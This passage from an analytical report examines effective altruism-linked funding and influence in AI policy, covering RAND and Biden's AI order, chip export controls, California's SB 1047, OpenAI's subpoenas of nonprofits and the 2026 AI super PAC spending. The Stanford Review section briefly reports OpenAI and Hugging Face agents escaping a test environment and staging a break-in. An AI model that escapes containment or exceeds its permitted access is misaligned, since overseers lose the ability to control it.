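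Open Philanthropy had begun that spring to give RAND money to spend at Matheny's discretion. He put the first gift into a training programme in technology policy and a research fund for policymakers, according to Open Philanthropy's announcement.

| Date | Gift to RAND | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Six months before the order |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The month Biden signed it |
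| 2024 | $2.5 million | After the order |
| Later than July 2024 | $6 million | After the order |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | After Trump had revoked it |

The later amounts come from Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* (2024) and *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*, and from Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025). They bring the total to $27 million, but only the first $5.5 million clearly arrived in time to pay for work on the order. RAND may have expected more grants, though, which would have given it a reason to please the donor.

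Matheny also had a tie to Anthropic, a company that the order would regulate. He was a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust while his staff were helping the White House. Trustees are not supposed to have a financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, but he still owed duties to both Anthropic and RAND.

He left the Trust in December 2023. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Anthropic's explanation that he wanted "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. That was the right decision, but it came after Biden had signed the order and in the same month as Politico's report. Stepping down before RAND sent any drafts would have been much better.

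Cruz was entitled to ask RAND exactly what it had drafted, but mistakes in his September 2024 letter weakened a reasonable inquiry. He wrote that Matheny was on the Trust, though Matheny had left nine months earlier, and he called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it never was.

### One provision from proposal to repeal

The most important provision is the reporting rule in section 4.2. It required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and how the models performed in safety tests. The term covered large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon.

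The initial threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations during training. A leading AI chip of the time could perform perhaps 400 trillion useful operations a second, so a developer would have needed about 32,000 of them running for three months to reach it. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, at about a fifth of the threshold. The rule therefore targeted the next generation of models from a few rich companies.

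- **July 2023:** Seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise the White House that they will test their models before release and share information about the risks.
- **August 2023:** Matheny publishes an article in the Washington Post under the headline "Here's a simple way to regulate powerful AI models".
- **19 September 2023:** Jeff Alstott, who runs RAND's centre for technology and security policy, gives a Senate subcommittee six recommendations.
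- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs the order. According to Cruz, it contains all six.
- **September 2024:** The Commerce Department proposes to make the reports quarterly.
- **20 January 2025:** Donald Trump revokes the order on his first day back in office, before the department has finished its rule.

The match of six out of six could have come about in two ways. RAND may have given the White House the ideas, or Alstott may have publicly recommended what he already knew the White House was planning, because RAND was advising it at the time. Only the drafts can show which happened. If the White House's version from before RAND's involvement lacked the threshold or the list of required reports, and RAND's draft contained them, that would be very strong evidence that RAND changed the text. Members of the public can start requesting Biden's presidential records in January 2030, although some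 may stay closed for longer.

Even those drafts would not show what would have happened without RAND. The companies had promised testing and some sharing of information three months earlier, and senators were discussing licences, which would have been much stricter. Biden would probably still have asked for reports of some kind, but it is less certain that he would have tied them to a number of computing operations.

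The answer also depends on whether one imagines only RAND missing or the whole EA-linked network. Without RAND, the White House could still have turned to people such as Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who had co-written a *Foreign Affairs* article that August on preventing an AI catastrophe. But his centre was EA-linked too. Without any EA-linked research on AI policy over the previous decade, officials might have had no worked-out proposal to use. This is the best argument that the money mattered, and it does not depend on anyone at RAND having acted wrongly.

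Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, disagrees. He told VentureBeat that officials had worked on AI "long before self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles", and that people who thought officials were being duped were wrong. Beall knew the department from the inside and said his company took no philanthropic money, but he was also defending his own record. Officials' earlier work on AI also doesn't show that they had a reporting rule ready for commercial developers.

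Cruz argued that the order protected established AI companies. The reporting rule does not fit that description, because it applied to the leading companies, including Anthropic, but not to small ones. It also did not require anyone to get permission to build a model.

### The warning to NIST

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, led by Republican chairman Frank Lucas and senior Democrat Zoe Lofgren, wrote to the director of NIST about its new AI Safety Institute, which planned to fund outside research. They wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from answering expert criticism, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). They asked NIST to brief their staff on how it would award the grants. Politico presented the letter as a warning about a possible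 grant to RAND.

The complaint from the House Science Committee's leaders is fair to make about a young field in which a single donor may support the researchers, their critics and the people who review both. It is also evidence against the idea that fellows control the offices they work in. Politico had found a Horizon fellow at the committee two months earlier, and its leaders still issued one of the sharpest official criticisms of AI safety research that year.

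But they did not want to close the institute. In February 2024, Lofgren and two other signatories, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, asked for another $10 million to help set it up (Rep. Haley Stevens's office, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

Two months later Paul Christiano, the former Open Philanthropy adviser, left Anthropic's Trust to become the institute's head of AI safety. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* treated his appointment as part of a wider pattern and cited his view that human-level AI would bring a 50% chance of doom. Christiano was a leading technical researcher who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, so NIST had ordinary reasons to hire him. His case shows access more clearly than any fellowship does, since he held the job himself. To show that he changed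 policy, critics would still need to name a test or standard that another well-qualified researcher would have written differently.

### Chips and China

In 2024, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* accused the movement of pushing Biden towards economic conflict. His administration had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Jacobin argued that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank with Open Philanthropy funding, had in effect directed the policy. Its reason was that current and former CSET staff in the White House had long written about using export controls to slow China's progress in AI.

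The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) later added details from government records. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Matheny, its founding director, worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Ben Buchanan, another senior CSET figure, under a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions.

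Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Taxpayers covered his work in the White House, so calling him a donor-funded official is misleading. Buchanan said that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken orders only from Biden and his senior aides. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

This is stronger evidence of changed policy text than anything in the Horizon cases, since Buchanan helped design a policy that people at his think tank had been writing about. It is harder to know what would have happened without CSET. Trump's first administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei and pressed the Netherlands to keep its most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Biden would very likely have been tough on Chinese technology anyway. CSET's researchers may have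 supplied the particular method of slowing Chinese AI by cutting off the chips used to train it.

Jacobin's criticism also contradicts that of Trump's allies. Jacobin argues that the movement is too hostile to China, while David Sacks argues that the movement's preferred rules would help China win. One movement could do both by restricting both Chinese and American companies, but then nobody could fairly describe it as working for either side.

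### Sunak's change of course

Politico's European edition made a similar accusation about Britain on 14 September 2023, in a report headlined "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". That March, Sunak's government had published a plan for light regulation of AI. In May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By June he had put Ian Hogarth, an investor who had written about the danger of "God-like AI", in charge of a new £100 million taskforce. In November Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

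The change was fast, and people who feared a catastrophe clearly had access. But in the same months, OpenAI released GPT-4 (in March), well-known scientists signed public warnings, and Sunak heard directly from chief executives who had their own reasons to discuss the distant future. No one has separated the effect of EA-linked advisers from these other influences. The advisers' influence also had limits, because Sunak set up a body to test models but proposed no law binding the companies that made them.

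### Fellows in the newsroom

Donors can also influence policy through what legislators read. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, also from November 2025, examined the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters' salaries at news organisations including Bloomberg, Time, the Guardian and NBC News. Open Philanthropy was Tarbell's largest donor. Tarbell took on 16 fellows in 2025, up from seven in 2024.

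The newspaper reviewed the fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. But its examples include deepfakes, bias, data centres' energy use and chatbots that encouraged eating disorders. These are mostly present harms, which the movement's critics on the left accuse it of ignoring. Reporters without Tarbell money at the same news organisations also write about these harms. The newspaper did not compare the two groups, so its review does not show whether the grants changed the coverage.

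Tarbell's fellow at NBC News wrote about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence opponents, including the Future of Life Institute, which funds Tarbell. NBC disclosed the connection, and Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said that fellows and their newsrooms had complete autonomy. Disclosure was the minimum, and NBC could have avoided the conflict of interest by assigning the story to another reporter.

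### What industry spends

Defenders of these programmes often point out that technology companies spend far more. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Horizon's recorded grants averaged about $10 million a year.

Politico reported on 3 December 2023 that Google, Microsoft and other firms were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. The law firm Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists six of these fellows and their hosts. The hosts include Heinrich and Rounds, so two of the senators leading on AI legislation each had an EA-linked fellow and an AAAS fellow.

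Outside funding of government staff was not new. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes a 2022 Politico report that the charitable venture of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and a large investor in AI, had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office.

| Channel | Scale | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellowships | More than 100 fellows and alumni by 2026 | Fellows and grantmakers, but not everyone who gives through a pass-through fund |
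| AAAS fellowships on AI | Six fellows in 2023 | The host offices. The companies' part drew little notice until Politico reported it |
| Lobbying by the five companies | Nearly $69 million in 2022 | Spending and subjects, in reports that the law requires every quarter |
| Industry-paid staff trips | A dozen aides on one trip to Austin | The sponsor and the trip, in travel disclosures to Congress |

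Horizon is one sizeable fellowship programme among several. The figure for its fellows comes from Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Another programme, TechCongress, had placed 130 fellows on Capitol Hill by the end of 2025, and 30 of them had become permanent staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025).

Companies can reach congressional staff through funded trips, without placing anyone in an office. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Sludge, 2026) describes tours of AI companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London, arranged by a group whose members include lobbyists for OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. Three months later, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that a technology trade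 group's nonprofit had flown a dozen aides to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

The spending comparison favours the movement less than it first appears to. The $69 million covered every subject the five companies lobbied on, including taxes and competition law. EA-linked donors gave CSET alone about $32 million a year from 2019 to 2021, nearly half that sum, though the lobbying total leaves out what companies give to think tanks. A fellow may also have more effect per dollar than a lobbyist, because the fellow works inside the office and writes its memos. The companies are at a clear disadvantage in one respect, because everyone knows what their lobbyists want.

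Zwetsloot himself said that fellowships were not a long-term solution and that government needed permanent experts. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* made the same case in 2026, arguing that such experts would make Congress less dependent on industry briefings and fellows. Tarbell publishes Transformer, so two organisations with EA-linked money have now recommended a change that Congress would have to pay for and that would make EA-linked fellows less necessary.

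### After the order

Trump's revocation of Biden's order ended the reporting rule. An April 2024 RAND paper had warned that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and advised Congress to consider permanent laws. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that Congress had still not regulated AI in any meaningful way by early 2026, more than two years after Politico described fellows in the offices that were supposed to write the legislation. If the network wanted a binding federal law on AI, it had not succeeded by then.

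The AI Safety Institute survived in another form. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported that its staff were preparing for dismissals in February 2025. That June the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the title. GovExec (2026) reported that by January 2026 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was describing an important role for the centre, which was in line to carry out security analyses of leading AI models.

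In May, Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) described an administration close to adopting many of the policies it had attacked. Trump was reportedly considering an order to bring government and industry together on AI. His officials had no wish to please effective altruists and were denouncing them by name four months later. Their change of mind suggests that a government facing more capable models will want to examine them regardless of who is on its staff. However, the people who first worked out how to examine such models often did so on EA-linked grants.

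## Disputes over bills and elections, 2024 to 2026

The argument over effective altruism became part of debates over several state AI bills from 2024 onward, and it extended to elections for Congress in 2026. Bills are easier to study than staff appointments because legislators publish the text and vote on it, and a governor who vetoes a bill usually explains why.

### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

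Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's SB 1047, which would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes such as a major cyberattack, and to be able to switch off any model they directly controlled. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* describes a proposed Board of Frontier Models, with nine members appointed by the governor and legislature.

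The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). At least two of them had EA-linked funding. Open Philanthropy had given millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, the Action Fund's sister organisation. Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode, has had support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Skype's Jaan Tallinn. The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, had a different interest, and its *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) gave equal prominence to CalCompute, a public cloud computing service the bill would have created.

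Opponents focused on the Center for AI Safety. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and might have gained customers from the bill. He gave up his stake in July 2024 after critics pointed this out. The complaint was fair as a concern about a conflict of interest, but it was poor evidence of ideology, since Hendrycks later became one of the fiercest critics of utilitarians at AI companies. Business groups mostly did not criticize the sponsors. The state's Chamber of Commerce thanked the governor for the veto and argued that the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's lead in AI (CalChamber, 2024).

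Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill used cost and computing power to decide which models it covered. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

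Newsom's veto message does not mention effective altruism or the sponsors' funders. Although he rejected the bill, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. The sponsors' ties to effective altruism may still have influenced his decision, because lobbyists may have raised them in private and a governor would be unlikely to include rumors about donors in a veto message. But he began the message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and their opposition is enough to explain some caution.

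Newsom's main objection also conflicts with the theory of regulatory capture. A law that also covered small models, as his reasoning suggests it should, would have imposed new costs on the start-ups that Marc Andreessen and David Sacks say they want to defend. Timnit Gebru would agree with more of the veto message, since she also thinks regulators should look at where a system is used and whom it can hurt.

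### The laws that passed

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading experts would help the state work out its next steps, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A year later he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, co-written by Alex Bores, a Democratic state assembly member.

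| Bill | Main duties | Developers covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Take precautions against catastrophe, keep the ability to shut models down | Those with models costing over $100 million to train | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Publish safety plans, protect employees who report dangers | Mainly those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Signed, September 2025 |
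| RAISE Act, New York | Check models for safety and disclose the results | Large developers | Signed, December 2025 |

SB 53 also singles out the biggest developers, so Newsom cannot have opposed all size thresholds. Its lighter duties probably better explain why he changed his mind. SB 1047 would have let the state judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, whereas SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose them. Anthropic's position changed too. It gave only tentative support to an amended SB 1047, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), but endorsed SB 53 outright.

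Critics made a similar accusation against both later laws. Sacks's charge of fear-mongering came about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, too late to affect it. In New York, Leading the Future, a political group funded by technology investors, named Bores as its main enemy in November 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul still signed his bill the following month. Three bills are too few to measure how much the accusation matters, but it has not been enough to stop a modest bill.

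### OpenAI's subpoenas

In early August 2025, OpenAI served two subpoenas, one on Encode and one on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, 2025). Calvin made them public in October, the same week as Sacks's attack on Anthropic. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofit critics that had received subpoenas from OpenAI (*OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, 2025). The groups called the subpoenas overly broad and a form of intimidation.

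OpenAI was then defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit. It suspected that Musk, and perhaps Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, were backing its critics, according to Gizmodo. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and that the company wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only sent "comments for harmonization with other standards," as quoted by The Decoder. An OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, accused the groups of avoiding the question of "who is really funding them", which she called the "more-than-million-dollar question".

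Calvin told a reporter that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that Encode's staff "actually care about this", according to The Decoder. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog that received a nearly identical subpoena. He said the group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have told OpenAI so if asked. Johnston said insurers then refused to cover the group because of the publicity around the subpoena.

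The suspicion about Zuckerberg was odd, because Meta had opposed SB 1047 and Encode had sponsored it. The suspicion about Musk was easier to understand, because Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case in the lawsuit, but most of the other groups had no role in the lawsuit. Asking who funds an advocacy group is reasonable, and Encode publishes a list of supporters. OpenAI went far beyond that question when it demanded the communications of the Midas Project, a small charity, with journalists.

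OpenAI suspected that a rival was funding its critics, while Sacks at the time blamed donors who feared AI. In both accounts, wealthy people were directing the critics, with little allowance for the possibility that critics already held their opinions and found funders who shared them.

### The money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on election advertising if it does not coordinate with the candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

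Leading the Future began in August 2025. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that its founders were responding to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. Public First, led by two former members of Congress, one from each party, formed months later to oppose Leading the Future. The table draws on election filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First* and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

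| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Largest named donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic staff, $3.2 million together, including $1 million from Dario Amodei |
| Allied nonprofit with unnamed donors | Build American AI, which runs issue campaigns | Public First Action, which pays for most of the super PACs' work |
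| Election spending | About $38 million | At least $26 million |

Both networks have also announced much larger fundraising totals, though much of that money cannot go to elections. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported Leading the Future's announcement that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) gave its opponent's total as $80 million at the end of June.

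In February 2026 Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, and many news organisations assumed the money would pay for election advertising. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the company had forbidden this. Anthropic revealed the restriction only when Transformer asked how the gift fitted with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Anthropic (2026) stated the same condition when it announced another $20 million in July. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) noted that Amodei's own $1 million had no such limit.

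The restriction keeps Anthropic's money from directly funding election work, but the money can still allow more election spending from other donations. A nonprofit such as Public First Action must usually keep its election work below half of its spending. If it spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections without reaching that limit. It also no longer needs those donors to pay for the education.

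Public First Action has not disclosed who most of its other donors are. Public First's two party committees had raised about $29.2 million by the end of September, and some 80% of it came directly from Public First Action, according to Transformer's tracker and its article *Defending Our Values PAC*. The six individuals named in earlier filings included Anthropic researchers and other people linked to effective altruism, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. One of them, the Berkeley researcher Michael Cohen, gave $500,000 to counteract the AI industry's political spending. Neither Dustin Moskovitz nor Coefficient Giving is among the largest named donors, though either could be among the unnamed ones.

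The strongest criticism of the movement over the elections is about donor secrecy. Public First Action lists accountability and transparency first among its AI policies but does not disclose who pays for its campaign advertising. Leading the Future names the donors to its super PACs. It also has a nonprofit that discloses less, but Transformer found in the spring that only Public First's nonprofit was passing money to super PACs.

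### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for a seat covering central Manhattan. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, or 42% of their spending on all the primaries.

Bores had support within effective altruism. In October 2025 the AI safety researcher Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, asked readers to donate to Bores, adding that he spoke for himself and not for the movement. A commenter praised the candidate's "great EA-minded staff". According to Transformer, by early June 2026 Anthropic employees had made 56 contributions worth $186,000 to Bores's campaign. OpenAI employees had made 21 worth $57,500, while their company's president was paying to defeat him. Transformer also lists $290,000 from Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee,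 to Dream NYC, a separate super PAC that supported only Bores.

Bores (2026) recalled learning in November that an AI super PAC would spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later the figure became at least $10 million. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, written in April, Neyman explains that he had expected Bores to say little about AI because voters did not care much about it, but the attack changed that.

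Leading the Future tried several messages:

- **State red tape.** Its first advertisement said that Bores wanted "Albany bureaucrats regulating AI" and would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.
- **Bankman-Fried.** The same advertisement, which Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* quotes, said he had backing from groups funded by "convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried". A later mailer, described by TodayOnChain, alleged a $100,000 donation from Bankman-Fried's political network.
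- **Palantir.** Another advertisement attacked Bores for having worked at the data company. His lawyers sent letters demanding that it come off the air.
- **Doomers.** The group's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, accused Bores of trying to "appease his ideologically motivated doomer supporters", in a statement that City & State (2026) printed. Vlasto later said that Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruist community had bought him.

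The Bankman-Fried line had the least to do with AI policy. Any money he gave to advocacy groups dates from before FTX collapsed in 2022, more than two years before the RAISE Act. The Palantir advertisement was even stranger, because the company's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's backers. The complaints that Bores was too close to a military contractor and too close to people frightened of AI share no obvious principle, and may not have had one, since BeInCrypto reports that the group's leaders had promised to run whatever campaign worked best.

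Micah Lasher, another state assembly member, won on 23 June with 39.1% of the vote to 35.0% for Bores, according to an Associated Press count cited in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Committees on the AI safety side had spent about $19 million supporting Bores, including $15 million from Public First's Democratic arm. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against him.

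Those totals omit $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, which brought the money on Lasher's side to about $18 million. Without it, Bores appears to have lost despite having more than twice as much outside money. Lasher had also been the favourite and had his own AI safety proposals. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warned against reading the result as a simple win for AI industry money, or as a sign that candidates would now avoid the subject. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," Lasher told the AI companies on election night, before promising to pursue much the same rules as Bores.

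No one knows whether the link to effective altruism lost Bores votes. Finding out would take a poll that asked voters which advertisements they had seen and how they had planned to vote beforehand. The attacks also made him nationally known, so overall they could have won or lost him votes. Kovacevich thinks both networks mainly meant to show other politicians what happens to people who write AI laws without the industry or with its safety-minded wing. Bores similarly warned that the spending would deter other legislators, according to Newsday (2026).

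EA-linked donors had faced a similar problem before, when Bankman-Fried's committee backed Carrick Flynn in Oregon. MIT Technology Review reported that one voter called Flynn "Mr. Creepy Funds". Bores was a much stronger candidate, who had a record in office and had gotten a law passed. Still, the donors became a major issue in both races, and both candidates lost.

The industry side did no better in November. Its largest spending in a competitive race was about $5 million from Leading the Future's committees for Darline Graham, a Republican who lost her Senate race in South Carolina. Most of its other general election money went to safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains why spending on safe seats makes a super PAC's success rate nearly worthless. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, backed the winner in all 74 races where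 its candidate was the favourite but in only 10 of the 18 close ones.

### The Stanford Review's investigation

On 29 October 2026, five days before the midterms and a month after the White House memo, the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026). The article makes the most ambitious version of the accusation, alleging a "premeditated effort" to build public support for a government-imposed slowdown. It says the movement exploited a break-in by OpenAI's agents, an open letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

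On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental agents had escaped a test environment. On 23 July Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that cited the episode, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act. Five days later 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the government to slow down automated AI development.

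| Subject | What the article documents | What it infers |
|---|---|---|
| The open letter | Encode and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, gave it organisational support | A wider network planned the campaign in advance |
| Page Hedley of Guidelight | An EA Forum account since 2015, a talk at a 2016 EA conference, a job at an EA-linked grantmaker | He was acting for the movement |
| Steven Adler of Guidelight | A donation to Public First's Democratic super PAC in April 2026 | He was working in step with Anthropic |
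| Lieu and Obernolte | Anthropic ranks first or second among sources of their campaign money | The donations help explain their bills |

The evidence on Hedley is the strongest and shows a long connection with effective altruism. But Wang's mention of $17.9 million that Hedley's former employer, Longview Philanthropy, received from the FTX Future Fund is misleading, because Hedley was a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025, well after the fund had shut down.

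The case against Adler is much weaker. Wang bases it on Adler's gift to a super PAC funded largely by Public First Action, which Anthropic largely funds. But Anthropic barred its money from being used in elections, and Adler gave $10,000, about 0.05% of what the super PAC had raised. Adler used to work on safety at OpenAI, which is a simpler reason for him to care about what its agents did. The figures for the two congressmen also need care, because companies may not give directly to federal candidates. Such rankings combine gifts from a company's employees and its political committee.

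The timing offers little support for the charge of premeditation, because nobody in the supposed network could have scheduled a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Obernolte was amending an existing bill, and legislators often keep a bill ready until the news gives them a reason to bring it forward. Matching dates can also mislead. Anthropic announced its second gift to Public First Action on 21 July, the day of the disclosure, but the announcement concerns Anthropic's own models and never mentions the break-in.

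The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already made a similar claim about Coxon. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fear was sincere but describes him as a longtime believer who chose when to speak out, with help from a network skilled at getting attention. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views. Fortune (2026) points out that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023 without reaching as many people. If the network could produce an audience that large at will, those earlier warnings should have reached more people. The summer's hacking episodes better explain the difference, although friends with large followings may have helped.

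Wang does show that EA-linked people organised part of the response to the break-in. Two nonprofits put their names to the letter, and getting 1,300 people to sign within a week takes organising. Organising a petition is an ordinary, public form of coordination. It is a stronger claim that a donor or leader told these groups what to do and they did it. Shared funding cannot prove that, because groups that already agree will react alike to the same news without instructions. Similarly, Peter Thiel, another co-founder of Palantir, helped start the *Stanford Review* in 1987, but that does not show that Palantir ordered the article.

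An investigator would need evidence that a funder directed the campaign, such as messages in which the funder set its timing or wording, or grants that depended on taking part. The letter's organisers could answer the narrower charge, that it was "premeditated", by publishing the first draft with its date. A draft from before 21 July would lend some support to that charge, though people who have worried about AI for ten years might well have already had a letter written.

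## Effects on public trust and on AI safety advocacy

Attacks on effective altruism could weaken AI safety advocacy by making the public distrust warnings about AI, making policymakers avoid the people who issue them, or pushing AI safety staff to leave the field or keep quiet. Pollsters have studied the public in some detail but have hardly studied policymakers or AI safety staff, although most of the accusations concern those two groups.

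### How many Americans know the term

In Pulse, the best survey on the subject, Rethink Priorities questioned about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the adult population on age, sex, income, race, education, region and party. Given a list of terms, 12% said they had heard of "effective altruism". But 8% said they had heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a phrase Rethink Priorities had invented to see how many people claim to know any plausible term.

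To check who knew about effective altruism, the researchers asked respondents who had picked it whether they had at least a basic understanding of it. Those who said yes had to explain it in their own words, and the researchers graded the explanations by a stringent and a permissive standard. An explanation met the stringent standard if it clearly stated a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or mentioned someone associated with the movement, including in connection with a scandal. The permissive standard also accepted vaguer answers that hinted at a core idea. Definitions copied from a website did not count.

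Only 1 to 2% of adults passed the test at the permissive level, and about 1% or fewer at the stringent one. The test may miss a few people who know the movement but answered carelessly, but most of the 12% had probably just recognised two familiar words.

The survey also asked about organisations and people. The table gives the shares who claimed to have heard of each.

| Name | Claimed to have heard of it |
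|---|---|
| Doctors Without Borders | 63% |
| OpenAI | 62% |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | 20% |
| Sam Altman | 18% |
| FTX | 16% |
| GiveWell | 6% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4% |
| 80,000 Hours | about 1% |

Poll respondents were no more likely to say they recognised William MacAskill or Nick Bostrom than a man the pollster had made up. Bankman-Fried was much better known than effective altruism, the movement he had embarrassed, even allowing for some respondents who falsely claimed to recognise him. That may be why Leading the Future's first advertisement against Alex Bores in New York named Bankman-Fried.

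### What informed people think

Only 1 to 2% of the 5,600 people surveyed passed the test, or about 56 to 112 people. Of these, 65 to 70% felt positively about effective altruism and 20 to 28%, or between 11 and 31 people, felt negatively. With so few people, the margin of error on a figure of 70% is roughly 8 to 12 points in either direction, and the weighting makes it somewhat wider.

The previous year's results show how unstable figures from such small groups are. *Pulse 2024* surveyed 4,890 adults and found 39 who passed at the stringent level and 34 who passed only at the permissive one. In the stringent group, 51% were positive and 38% negative. Among everyone who passed at either level, the figures were 70% and 22%. One reader asked why the pollster had not mentioned that people seem to like effective altruism less the more they know about it. The survey team answered that the levels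 recorded how sure it was that someone had come across the movement, not how much the person knew, and that the groups were very small. The 2025 results support the team, because the difference in positive views between the two levels had shrunk to about five points.

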